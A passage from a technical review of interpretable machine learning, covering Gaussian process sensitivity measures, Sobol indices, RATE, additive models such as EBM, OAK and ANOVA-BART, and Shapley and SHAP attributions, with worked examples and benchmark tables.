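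Length scales are still useful for screening out inert inputs, but they aren't guaranteed to identify them correctly. Cai found no theorem showing that a cut-off on 1/ℓⱼ recovers the relevant inputs, even with unlimited data. Jiang and Tokdar proved such a result in 2021 for a different model, whose prior explicitly includes or excludes each input. Cai also tested ARD with 150 observations, three relevant inputs and a growing number of inert ones. With 40 inputs in total, the two strongest still stood out, but the weakest relevant input was almost indistinguishable from the inert ones. Using an artificial inert input as a benchmark for the cut-off is better than choosing a number arbitrarily.

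### Averaging over the other inputs

Oakley and O'Hagan showed in 2004 how to get sensitivity measures from the functions themselves. If the inputs are independent, averaging the posterior mean over every input except xj only requires averaging the kernel's other factors. Let cᵢₘ be the average of the factor for input m in the bump of row i. The average of the posterior mean at a fixed xj is then

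Σᵢ dᵢ exp(−(xj − xᵢj)² / 2ℓj²), where dᵢ = αᵢ s² × the product of cᵢₘ over all inputs m except j.

Subtracting the overall mean gives the main effect of input j, which is a curve that an analyst can plot. For some kernels and input distributions, the averages have exact formulas. With the Gaussian kernel they are

uniform input between 0 and 1: cᵢₘ = ℓₘ√(2π) [Φ((1 − xᵢₘ)/ℓₘ) − Φ(−xᵢₘ/ℓₘ)]

standard normal input: cᵢₘ = ℓₘ/√(1 + ℓₘ²) × exp(−xᵢₘ² / 2(1 + ℓₘ²)),

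where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The variance of the main effect is the double sum of dᵢdₖ times the covariance between the factors for xj in rows i and k. This covariance also has an exact formula in both cases. The sum has the same form as the one over the leaves of a tree ensemble, with bumps in place of boxes, and it has n² terms, or 250,000 for 500 rows. Dividing the main effect's variance by the variance of the posterior mean gives a first-order Sobol index, and the same calculation with larger sets of inputs gives the other indices. For other kernels or input distributions, pick-freeze sampling estimates the same indices. If the inputs are dependent, the averages no longer split into one factor per input, and the components have to satisfy hierarchical orthogonality instead.

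In the counterexample to length-scale ranking, a posterior mean close to f would give sensitivity indices close to 94% and 6%, whatever the fitted length scales.

### The distribution of an index

The posterior mean is only one function, and other functions that fit the data have different Sobol indices.

Suppose f = X1 + bX2, where the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the posterior distribution of b is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. This is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. Its posterior mean is X1, so X2 has a sensitivity index of zero there. In a function drawn from the posterior, the index of X2 is b²/(1 + b²), which is almost always positive. Half of the draws have an index above 10%, and one in twenty has an index above 49%.

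| Quantity | Value for X2 |
|---|---|
| Index of the posterior mean | 0% |
| Average index of the posterior functions | 16% |
| Average variance due to X2, divided by average total variance | 20% |

The zero arises because the sign of the slope is unknown, so it isn't evidence that X2 has no effect. The 16% isn't evidence that X2 matters either, because uncertainty about b raises the average of b² even if the true slope is zero. Only the distribution shows that the data have not determined whether X2 matters. The ratio in the bottom row is convenient because both averages have exact formulas in the cases above, but it is not the average index. The three values converge as data accumulate and the posterior narrows.

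Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Gaussian Processes*, explain how to estimate the distribution. The direct method draws the outputs at all the required points jointly, which soon becomes too expensive. For the earlier pick-freeze design with 11,000 evaluations, the covariance matrix has 121 million entries. It is cheaper to draw approximate functions that the analyst can evaluate anywhere:

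1. Draw a function g from the prior. A method called random Fourier features builds g as a sum of cosine waves with random frequencies and weights.
2. Correct g so that it fits the data: h(x) = g(x) + k(x, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹(y − g(X) − e), where e is a fresh draw of the noise.
3. Compute the Sobol indices of h by pick-freeze.
4. Repeat with new draws, and report the mean and spread of the indices.

In the earlier one-input example, the only observation is an output of 2 at x = 0, and the kernel value between 0 and 1 is 0.61. If g is 0.5 at x = 0 and −0.3 at x = 1, it is 1.5 below the observation. The correction adds 1.5 at x = 0 and 0.61 × 1.5 = 0.91 at x = 1, so h is 2 at x = 0 and −0.3 + 0.91 = 0.61 at x = 1. With another draw of g, h would still be 2 at x = 0 but would usually have a different value at x = 1.

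The resulting spread covers uncertainty about the function for given kernel parameters. It is too narrow if the analyst fixes the length scales, s² and σ² at uncertain estimates. A fully Bayesian analysis also draws these parameters from a posterior, which takes much more computation.

### RATE

Geneticists often have thousands of inputs and want to know which ones to investigate. Crawford, Flaxman and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Prioritization in Nonlinear Black Box Methods*, designed RATE, short for "relative centrality", for this purpose. It works for any regressor that provides a posterior distribution of functions:

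1. Draw many functions from the posterior and record the values f of each one at the n observed rows.
2. Project each function onto the inputs by computing β̃ = X⁺f, where X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of inputs. If there are fewer inputs than rows and none is redundant, this is an ordinary linear regression of f on the inputs. It gives one effect size per input.
3. For each input j, compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of all the other effect sizes and their distribution given that β̃ⱼ = 0.
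4. Divide by the sum over all inputs, so that the RATE values add up to 1.

The third step is there because, as *A Simple Approach for Local and Global Variable Importance* (2023) notes, an effect size on its own does not determine importance, any more than a regression coefficient does. Crawford and colleagues approximate the distribution of the effect sizes as normal. Their formula for the divergence then simplifies to

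KLDⱼ = ½ [log(1 − qⱼ) + (1 + zⱼ²) qⱼ/(1 − qⱼ)].

Here zⱼ is the posterior mean of β̃ⱼ divided by its posterior standard deviation, and qⱼ is the share of its posterior variance that the other effect sizes can predict. RATE therefore depends on both the strength of the evidence for an effect and how well the other effect sizes predict it. An input with z = 10 and q = 0.01 has a divergence of 0.5, while one with z = 3 and q = 0.5 has a divergence of 4.7. The second input ranks far higher, even though the first has much stronger evidence for an effect. If q is zero, the divergence is zero however large the effect.

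RATE favours inputs that are connected to others, as Crawford and colleagues intend, so its values are not shares of variance.

A first simulation used 25 independent genetic variants for 2,000 individuals, and three of the variants together explained 60% of a trait's variance. RATE ranked those three highest. Setting their effects to zero one after another made the RATE values of the remaining variants nearly equal.

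A harder test compared RATE with the lasso, the elastic net, a Bayesian variable selection model and the standard test of one variant at a time. It used real genotypes of 2,938 people at 5,747 variants on chromosome 22. Thirty variants explained 30% of the variance in a simulated trait. In some simulations their effects were all additive, and in others half of the explained variance came from interactions. Without population structure, meaning trait differences that follow ancestry, RATE was comparable to its competitors, though the one-at-a-time test did better. When population structure explained another 30% of the variance, RATE consistently did best.

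The second result probably exaggerates RATE's advantage. None of the fitted models included the ancestry variables that created the structure, and a Gaussian kernel partly corrects for relatedness without them. Geneticists normally add these variables to one-at-a-time tests, which would have narrowed the gap.

Crawford and colleagues select variants whose RATE exceeds 1/p, the value each would have if all p variants were equally important. In one setting with population structure, they compared the share of truly relevant variants each method selected at its usual cut-off.

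| Method and cut-off | Additive effects only | Half interactions |
|---|---|---|
| RATE above 1/p | 78% | 72% |
| One-at-a-time test, corrected for multiple testing | 46% | 32% |
| Bayesian variable selection, probability above 0.5 | 37% | 24% |

These percentages mostly reflect the different cut-offs. The RATE values add up to 1, so unless they are all equal, at least one exceeds 1/p even if no variant has any effect. The one-at-a-time cut-off, by contrast, is designed to make even a single false positive unlikely. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that RATE may select slightly more false positives, and they provide a separate check of how far the values are from uniform.

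They also analysed two real data sets. For six chemical traits of 403 *Arabidopsis* plants, RATE and the one-at-a-time test gave similar results. Additive effects dominated all six traits, so a nonlinear model had little to add. The other data set covered three traits and roughly 10,000 variants in about 2,000 related mice, and interactions made up most of the genetic variance. RATE flagged regions of the genome that the one-at-a-time test did not. For body weight, these included variants on chromosomes 7 and 10 that earlier computational studies had linked to body composition. This agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows the full list of relevant variants, so the false positives can't be counted.

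### What a linear projection loses

The projection keeps only the part of a function that straight lines can reproduce. In f = 2x1 + 0.2 sin(4πx2), it gives x1 an effect size of 2 and x2 an effect size of −0.19. The line for x2 explains only 15% of the sine curve's variance, and it slopes downwards although the curve rises as often as it falls. The projection still ranks the two inputs correctly here, whereas inverse length scales do not.

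Pure interactions do not show up in the effect sizes. In the earlier function (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5) + 0.5(x3 − 0.5), the effect sizes of x1 and x2 are zero, although each has a total Sobol index of 25%. Crawford and colleagues argue that a variant's effect size sums up its interactions with all the others, but this is true only of interactions that change the variant's average effect. Every relevant variant in their larger simulation also had an additive effect, so the simulation did not test variants that act only through interactions.

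When there are more inputs than rows, as on chromosome 22, the projection can reproduce almost any values at the observed rows. It still doesn't identify interactions, because it represents them as small linear effects spread over many variants. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that RATE cannot distinguish linear from nonlinear effects. RATE is also slow, because its computing time grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of inputs. They suggest first choosing candidates with a faster test, but testing one variant at a time would discard inputs that act only through interactions.

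## Models built to be decomposable and what they cost in accuracy

The methods described so far decompose a regressor that has already been fitted. An analyst can instead build the regressor from components that can each be plotted directly. The usual objection is that this lowers accuracy.

### What the trade-off claim assumes

Stated exactly, the claim is that restricting a regressor so that people can read its components makes its predictions less accurate. This requires three things to be true:

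- The regression function has structure that the restricted model cannot represent.
- Missing this structure costs more accuracy than the restriction saves. A restricted model has less to estimate, so it can do better when data are limited.
- The unrestricted regressor actually finds the missing structure.

The functional ANOVA components of a function add up to it exactly, so the restriction in a decomposable model comes from leaving out interactions above some order. If the inputs are independent, the smallest possible squared error from leaving them out is the total variance of the omitted components. In the earlier three-input function, main effects alone miss 25% of the variance, and adding the interaction between x1 and x2 recovers all of it. For the product of three independent inputs that are each −1 or 1, a model with every main effect and every pairwise interaction explains none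 of the variance.

Correlation between inputs can reduce the loss in accuracy. In the earlier example of a product of two normal inputs, main effects explain 95% of the variance when the correlation is 0.8.

### Generalized additive models with selected pairs

A generalized additive model, or GAM, has the form

f(x) = f0 + f1(x1) + … + fp(xp).

Each fj can be any curve, so the model is about as easy to read as a linear regression, but it contains no interactions. Lou, Caruana, Gehrke and Hooker extended it in 2013 with a limited number of two-input terms, which an analyst can plot as maps. The best-known program for fitting such models is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. It came from Microsoft Research, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), and works roughly as follows:

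1. Divide each numerical input into bins.
2. Go through the inputs in turn. For each one, fit a small tree that splits on that input alone to the current errors, and add a small fraction of its predictions to the model. Repeat this for many rounds.
3. Add up all the trees for each input, which gives one number per bin.
4. Rank the pairs of inputs by how much a rough fit on each pair would reduce the remaining errors. Keep the best few and boost on them in the same way.

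A prediction is the sum of a constant, one number per input and one number per selected pair of inputs, so listing these numbers explains the prediction exactly.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares EBMs with boosted trees on 40 classification data sets, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EBMs averaged 0.9188, LightGBM 0.9174 and XGBoost 0.9168. The small lead comes entirely from 16 synthetic data sets. On the 24 real ones, the averages imply about 0.908 for EBMs and between 0.908 and 0.909 for the boosted trees, so neither type of model is visibly better.

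There is less evidence for regression. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) compared models on 55 regression data sets, but it ran EBMs without pairwise interaction terms to save computation, so its EBMs were plain GAMs.

### Why the components of an additive Gaussian process are ambiguous

Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen built an additive Gaussian process in 2011. They gave each input its own kernel kj and combined these kernels into

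k(x, x′) = w1 Σⱼ kj + w2 Σⱼ﹤ₘ kj km + … + wp k1k2…kp.

The first sum produces main effects, the second produces pairwise interactions, and so on. The weights w1, …, wp, which the analyst estimates from the data, control the prior variance of each order.

The trouble is that many sets of components give the same predictions. Adding 1 to f1 and subtracting 1 from f2 changes nothing, for instance. More seriously, a product of two ordinary kernels can also produce functions that vary mainly with one input, so an interaction term can absorb main effects. Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, demonstrated this with noisy data from

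f(x) = x1² − 2x2 + cos(3x1) sin(5x2).

Fitting the additive Gaussian process from nine random starts produced three different sets of kernel parameters. In the plotted fit, averaging the interaction term over x2 left a parabola in x1, which belongs in the main effect of x1.

### The orthogonal additive kernel

Their remedy, which builds on work by Durrande and colleagues, is to allow only functions that average to zero over the input. The constrained kernel is

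k̃(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − m(x) m(x′) / c,

where m(x) = E[k(x, Z)], c = E[k(Z, Z′)], and Z and Z′ are independent draws of the input. The formula is the usual one for updating a Gaussian process on a single noise-free observation. Here the "observation" is that the average of the function over the input distribution is zero. The covariance between f(x) and that average is m(x), and the variance of the average is c. Subtracting the second term therefore removes the part of the prior that would give the function a nonzero mean.

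Take an input that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a kernel of 1 for equal values and 0.6 for different ones. Then m and c are both 0.8, so k̃ is 0.2 for equal values and −0.2 for different ones. The function's two values now have a correlation of −1. Every function from this prior takes some value a at 0 and −a at 1, which is exactly what a main effect of a balanced binary input looks like. For the Gaussian kernel and a standard normal input, the formula becomes

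k̃(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²) − [ℓ√(ℓ² + 2)/(ℓ² + 1)] exp(−(x² + x′²)/2(ℓ² + 1)).

Interactions use products of constrained kernels. These products average to zero over each of their inputs separately, as the functional ANOVA requires when inputs are independent. Adding a constant w0 for the overall mean gives the orthogonal additive kernel (OAK). In the example above, all nine starts led to the same parameters.

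With 20 inputs the kernel contains over a million products, and the fit needs their sum for every pair of rows. Newton's identities give the sum without listing them. Let zj be the value of k̃j for a given pair of rows, let Sq be the sum of the q-th powers of all the zj, and let Ed be the sum of all products of d different zj. Starting from E0 = 1,

Ed = (1/d) [Ed−1 S1 − Ed−2 S2 + Ed−3 S3 − … ± E0 Sd].

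For three inputs with values 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum S1 is 0.8 and the sum of squares S2 is 0.30. This gives E1 = 0.8 and E2 = ½(0.64 − 0.30) = 0.17, which equals the sum of the pairwise products, 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02. For 20 inputs, the recursion takes several hundred multiplications instead of a million.

The Sobol indices also have a closed form. Let α be the weights on the rows of data, as in any Gaussian process, and let u be a set of d inputs. The posterior mean of its component and the variance of that mean are

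fu(x) = wd Σᵢ αᵢ Πj∈u k̃j(xj, xᵢj)

Var(fu) = wd² Σᵢ Σₖ αᵢαₖ Πj∈u E[k̃j(Xj, xᵢj) k̃j(Xj, xₖj)].

Each component already averages to zero, so the analyst doesn't have to subtract the components of smaller sets of inputs, as they would with an ordinary kernel. Like other indices of a posterior mean, these indices leave out the uncertainty about the function.

### Accuracy and number of components

On 24 regression data sets, Lu and colleagues compared OAK with an unrestricted sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data by a limited number of points to save computation. The table gives root mean squared errors on new data, scaled so that always predicting the mean scores about 1. The support vector machine also uses a Gaussian kernel.

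| Data set | OAK | Unrestricted sparse process | Support vector machine | Boosted trees | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Pendulum | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Kin40k | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Airfoil | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Protein | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Pol | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
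| Median of all 24 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

OAK was more accurate than the unrestricted Gaussian process on 14 data sets, less accurate on nine and equal on one. Their average errors were almost the same, at 0.475 and 0.478. Boosted trees averaged 0.455 and a neural network 0.445, both with default settings.

The average hides large differences in both directions, and not all of them are relevant to the trade-off. On airfoil, protein and pol, OAK did worse than even a linear model. A sum of flexible curves can represent a straight line, so the fitting procedure probably caused these losses, not the additive structure. On kin40k, OAK beat the sparse process, but the support vector machine had less than a third of the sparse process's error. The sparse process, though unrestricted, had evidently missed most of the structure in the data, so OAK's better result doesn't show that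 giving up that structure would cause little loss of accuracy.

On a smaller collection of ten data sets, Lu and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between the decomposable model and an ordinary Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel.

The small number of components OAK needed is more striking. On pumadyn, a simulated robot arm, two main effects and one pairwise interaction, out of 255 possible components, explained more than 99% of the variance. The unconstrained additive process was equally accurate but needed an interaction among all eight inputs. Friedman found the same structure in a 32-input version of the robot-arm data, using function trees with only two of the inputs and one interaction between them.

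Results were similar on two classification problems, where OAK was limited to interactions between pairs of inputs. On simulated particle collisions, ten components were enough to reach an AUC of 0.865, compared with 0.852 for an unrestricted sparse Gaussian process and 0.867 for the best neural network. For predicting which customers leave a bank, about five components were enough to reach an AUC of 0.856, similar to XGBoost's 0.853.

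### BART with one component per tree

Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, carry the idea over to BART. In their version, ANOVA-BART, each tree belongs to a single component and has the form

T(x) = β Πj∈u (1 if xj ≤ cj, and aj if xj > cj).

Here u is the tree's set of inputs, cj is its cut-point on input j, and aj is the negative of the ratio between the share of rows at or below the cut and the share above it. If 75% of rows are at or below the cut, aj is −3. A one-input tree then predicts β for those rows and −3β for the rest, so its predictions average to zero. The component for u is the sum of all the trees with that set of inputs.

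The sampler changes the number of trees as well as their inputs, cut-points and heights. Large sets of inputs have a low prior probability, but the analyst doesn't have to fix a maximum order in advance.

Park and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to the true function at nearly the best possible rate. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the root mean squared error shrinks like n^(−a/(2a + d)), where n is the number of rows, a measures smoothness and d is the highest order of interaction in the true function. With a = 1, ten times as many rows reduce the error by a factor of 1.8 if the true function has no interactions beyond pairwise ones, but only by 1.3 if it has an eight-way interaction. In theory, this is why leaving out high-order interactions can improve accuracy. Under a further condition on the input density, each component also converges at this rate, which is not guaranteed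 for ordinary BART.

The experiments used five random splits of each data set. The table gives root mean squared errors for the four regression problems. The last column shows results for a neural additive model, a GAM made of small neural networks, extended for these experiments to include pairs of inputs.

| Data set | ANOVA-BART | BART | Neural additive model, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.45 | 4.07 | 3.83 |
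| Abalone | 2.11 | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| Mpg | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Servo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

ANOVA-BART had a lower error than BART on all four data sets, though by about one standard error or less. On the standard Friedman function with 1,000 rows, BART's error was slightly lower with ten inputs (1.17 against 1.19) and slightly higher with 100 (1.30 against 1.28). Building in the decomposition does not seem to have measurably reduced accuracy on these small data sets.

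Constraining the components also made them more reproducible. Park and colleagues refitted ANOVA-BART and the neural additive model, which has no such constraint, to resampled data. ANOVA-BART's components varied less on all six data sets they tried.

### Outputs that are curves

Some simulators return a curve instead of a single number. In *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) study an aircraft fuselage that ten actuators push and pull into shape. The output is the deformation at 100 points around the edge.

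Treating the position t on the edge as an eleventh input is unhelpful, because t alone then accounts for 94% of the variance. The model instead multiplies each component's constrained kernel by an ordinary kernel for t. The constant becomes an average curve f0(t), and each component averages to zero over its inputs at every position. This gives Sobol indices at each position, and averaging the variances over all positions gives one overall index per component.

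For outputs on a regular grid, the covariance matrix splits into one part for the inputs and one for the positions. The heaviest calculations then scale with the cubes of the number of runs (8,000) and the number of positions (100) instead of the cube of the number of observations (800,000), which reduces computation by a factor of about a million.

Main effects explained more than 99.77% of the variance, so ten components describe the simulator almost completely. This is expected from the physics, since the forces act in one plane and their effects add approximately like vectors. The fuselage example shows how few components a real problem can need. Tan and colleagues compared their model only with a polynomial method that also splits the output into components, so the example doesn't show how accurate an unrestricted Gaussian process would have been.

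### When pairs are not enough

The decomposable models above were mostly about as accurate as their unrestricted counterparts because the data needed few high-order interactions. TreeHFD's residuals of at most 3% on nine data sets support this explanation. These results don't show that pairwise interactions are always enough.

Servo, in the table above, is one exception. The neural additive model and a spline-based method, both limited to pairwise interactions, had errors of about 0.8, more than twice those of BART and ANOVA-BART. The second most important component in ANOVA-BART was a three-way interaction. Madelon, an artificial classification problem with 500 inputs, is an even clearer exception. The two pairwise methods had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.87 for ANOVA-BART and 0.5 for guessing.

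Friedman tested whether higher-order interactions were needed by refitting function trees with some interactions forbidden. In data on how long a graphics processor takes to multiply matrices under 241,600 combinations of 14 settings, forbidding a single four-way interaction clearly raised the error. Forbidding three-way interactions also clearly raised the error for hourly bike rentals, because the effect of temperature at a given hour depends on whether it is a working day.

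The size of such a loss also matters. Function trees had an error of 0.34 standard deviations on the bike rentals. If a model failed to capture another 3% of the variance, the residual that TreeHFD left on bike-sharing data, the error would rise to about 0.38, which Friedman reports for a random forest with default settings. Many analysts would accept that error in exchange for plots they can read.

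Leaving out a high-order interaction can also make the remaining components misleading. One of Friedman's simulated functions contains the term

15(x4 + 0.4)(x5 − 0.6)(x6 + 0.2),

where x6 averages zero. Averaged over x6, the interaction of x4 and x5 is 3x4x5, which looks weak. But it is 33x4x5 when x6 is 2 and −27x4x5 when x6 is −2. Someone who saw only the pairwise map would conclude that x4 and x5 hardly interact. The map is the correct functional ANOVA component, but it averages over two strong and opposite effects.

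### Restricting the model or explaining it afterwards

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for restricting the model. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that different algorithms usually reach similar accuracy on tables with meaningful inputs, and that a readable model helps people find mistakes in the data. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved accuracy significantly, a benefit that benchmarks with fixed data can't show.

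Rudin's other main argument is that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" somewhere. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the model. An explanation may also use different inputs from the model. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both correlated with race. A simple imitation of it could predict well using race, but would give a judge a false account of how the model works. Rudin thinks journalists made this mistake when they accused COMPAS, the US reoffending score, of depending on race.

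Complex models are also more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if 1% of the entries contain a typing error, about 73% of cases have at least one. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does.

The accuracy argument is a convincing reason to try a readable model first, but it is too strong as a general claim about algorithms. On BeyondArena's regression problems, linear models were far less accurate than boosted trees and pretrained models. The later survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) still maintains that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy, even on fixed data. The results for EBMs, OAK and ANOVA-BART support this in comparisons with boosted trees, BART or Gaussian processes, but none of them compares a readable model with the pretrained models that now lead.

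The argument about faithfulness is strongest against explanations that imitate a model loosely. It is weaker against a functional ANOVA of the model itself, because the components add up to the predictions exactly, and if the analyst stops at pairs, the residual measures how much is missing. An ensemble with a residual of 1% is already close to a readable model, though Rudin could fairly reply that one might as well predict with the curves and maps. The case for starting with an unrestricted model is that the analyst can then find out which interactions matter, rather than deciding beforehand as the methods limited to pairs did on Servo.

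*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and choosing a complex one only if the gain is significant and relevant. GAMs are a natural intermediate step. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) predicts that they will remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small data sets, but fall behind where high-order interactions dominate. An analyst can check which case applies by fitting main effects, then pairwise interactions, then an unrestricted model, and seeing where the error on new data stops falling.

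### Correlated inputs and too many components

OAK, ANOVA-BART and the fuselage model make each component average to zero over each of its inputs separately, ignoring any dependence between inputs. The components are uncorrelated only if the inputs are independent, an assumption that Lu and colleagues list as a limitation. When inputs are correlated, the variances of the components may not add up to the variance of f.

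For the earlier product of two correlated normal inputs, these models give a pure interaction whatever the correlation, whereas a hierarchically orthogonal decomposition assigns part of the variance to main effects. The theorem on ANOVA-BART's components allows correlated inputs, but the recovered components are still defined as if the inputs were independent. To get hierarchically orthogonal components, an analyst can apply purification or TreeHFD's approach to the fitted model.

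Decomposable models also become harder to read as the number of components grows. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only seven things at once, give or take two. The three components for the robot arm and the five for the bank's customers are within that limit. A model with 20 inputs and all their pairs has 210 components, and one with 100 inputs has 5,050. Each component is a simple plot, but nobody can keep track of all of them, and an input's overall influence is spread over every plot in which it appears.

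In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025) call this problem "cognitively intractable", compare it to reading a random forest tree by tree, and add that even a GAM may be opaque to a doctor. They conclude that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, although their main experiments measure computing time and how well methods rank the influential inputs, not predictive accuracy. For models with many components, they combine all the components that involve an input into one number, splitting each interaction equally among its inputs.

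## Shapley values: dividing interactions and shared information among inputs

Shapley values add up to 100% even when inputs interact, unlike first-order and total Sobol indices. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members. They require a value function v, which assigns a worth v(S) to every set of inputs S. Most disputes about Shapley values concern which value function to use.

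### Four axioms and equal division

The Shapley value of input j is its average contribution over all p! orders in which the inputs could join:

φj = average of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), where S is the set of inputs that come before j.

LMG is the special case in which v(S) is the R² of a linear regression on S. Owen and Prieur list four properties that only this rule has:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the full set.
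- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same worth to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Additivity: if the worth is the sum of two value functions, each input's share is the sum of its shares under the two.

It is easy to see why no other rule qualifies. Let m(u) be the worth of a set u beyond what its smaller subsets account for, so that v(S) is the sum of m(u) over all sets u contained in S. By additivity, an analyst can divide each m(u) separately. Inputs outside u add nothing to this piece, so they get zero. The members of u are interchangeable in it, so they get equal shares. Therefore

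φj = sum of m(u)/|u| over all sets u that contain j,

where |u| is the number of inputs in u.

### Shapley effects

Shapley effects divide the output variance among the inputs. The worth of a set S of inputs is the variance it explains, v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S]), and with independent inputs m(u) is the variance of the functional ANOVA component for u. In the function (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5) + 0.5(x3 − 0.5), the main effect of x3 accounts for 75% of the variance and the interaction of x1 and x2 for 25%, so the Shapley effects are 12.5% for x1, 12.5% for x2 and 75% for x3.

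The axioms split the interaction equally because it needs both inputs and nothing in the function assigns it to either. A Shapley effect of 12.5% doesn't show whether it comes from an input's main effect or from half of an interaction. With independent inputs, the Shapley effect lies between the first-order and total indices (0% and 25% for x1), so it makes sense to report all three. Horiguchi and Pratola suggest the midpoint of the two indices as a crude estimate of the Shapley effect. The midpoint is exact if no interaction involves more than two inputs, and it can be close even when some do. In their example, a product of five one-input functions, the first input has a first-order index of 41.1% and a total index of 55.8%. The midpoint is 48.5% and the Shapley effect is 48.2%.

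Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley effects mainly for dependent inputs. Shapley effects exist for any joint distribution under which f has finite variance, and they are never negative, because learning one more input cannot lower the explained variance. Suppose (x1, x2) is equally likely to be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0), and f = x1. Knowing x2 explains a quarter of the variance of f, so x2 gets 12.5% of the variance and x1 gets 87.5%, even though x2 has a zero coefficient in f. Whether such an input should get any credit is a familiar dispute. The density condition for functional ANOVA fails in this example, but the Shapley effects still exist.

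A Shapley effect divides interactions and shared information by the same rule, so its value doesn't show which of them it has divided. For the product of two normal inputs with correlation r, symmetry gives each input 50% at every r. But at r = 0, neither input helps predict the product without the other, while at r = 0.95, either one is nearly enough alone.

### SHAP values

A SHAP value divides one prediction. The worth of a set is the prediction to expect when only the inputs in that set are known, so the SHAP values add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the gap between this prediction and the average one. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the name in 2017. In the three-input function the average prediction is zero, and the interaction at the given point splits equally:

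| x1, x2, x3 | Prediction | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 | SHAP value of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Analysts often rank inputs globally by averaging their absolute SHAP values over many cases, but these averages are not Shapley effects. Here the averages are 1/32 for x1 and x2 and 1/8 for x3, or 16.7%, 16.7% and 66.7% of their total. With independent inputs, an input's Shapley effect equals the covariance between its SHAP value and the prediction, divided by the variance of the predictions.

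### Three value functions for dependent inputs

"The prediction to expect when only some inputs are known" has more than one meaning when inputs depend on one another. Researchers have proposed at least three versions, and the first two are the targets from the earlier test of TreeSHAP:

- Observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where the missing inputs depend on the known ones.
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where they do not.
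- Functional ANOVA: v(S) is the sum of the components for S and all its subsets, evaluated at x.

All three agree when the inputs are independent. The table shows two cases where they differ, both with normal inputs of mean 0 and variance 1. The functional ANOVA column uses hierarchical orthogonality, and each cell gives the SHAP value of x1 followed by that of x2.

| Function and case | Observational | Interventional | Functional ANOVA |
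|---|---|---|---|
| f = X1, correlation 0.8, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| f = X1X2, correlation 0.5, at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 | 1.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.35, 0.15 |

In the top row, the observational version gives most of the credit to an input that the function ignores. Learning x2 = 2 raises the expected value of X1 to 1.6, and learning x1 then lowers it to 1. This attribution correctly describes how the information changes an observer's expectation, but not how the function works.

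The interventional version always gives an ignored input zero, because changing that input never changes f. However, like permutation importance, it evaluates f at combinations of inputs that may never occur. If X1 and X2 are always equal, the models f = X1 and f = X2 make the same prediction in every possible case, but interventional SHAP gives all the credit to X1 in the first model and to X2 in the second. This difference is useful to someone auditing the program but not to someone studying the population. The observational version gives each input half the credit under either model.

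*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes the usual framing of this dispute as a choice between being "true to the data" and "true to the model". The two sides want answers to different questions, so neither is wrong. The observational version is much harder to compute because it needs a conditional distribution for every set of known inputs, which means 1,022 distributions for ten inputs.

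Mohammadi and colleagues use the functional ANOVA version, following earlier work by Fumagalli and others. This version is attractive because a model made of components already contains every v(S), so none has to be estimated. With hierarchical orthogonality, it also gives zero to the ignored input in the top row. But it follows the convention of assigning variation to main effects where possible, which is why x1 gets 1.35 in the bottom row.

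The components in Mohammadi and colleagues' own models average to zero when the inputs are treated as independent. Summing them gives the same result as drawing every missing input separately from its own distribution. This interventional calculation ignores even the dependence among the missing inputs. For the bottom row, it assigns 1 to each input, measured from a constant of 0 instead of the true average of 0.5.

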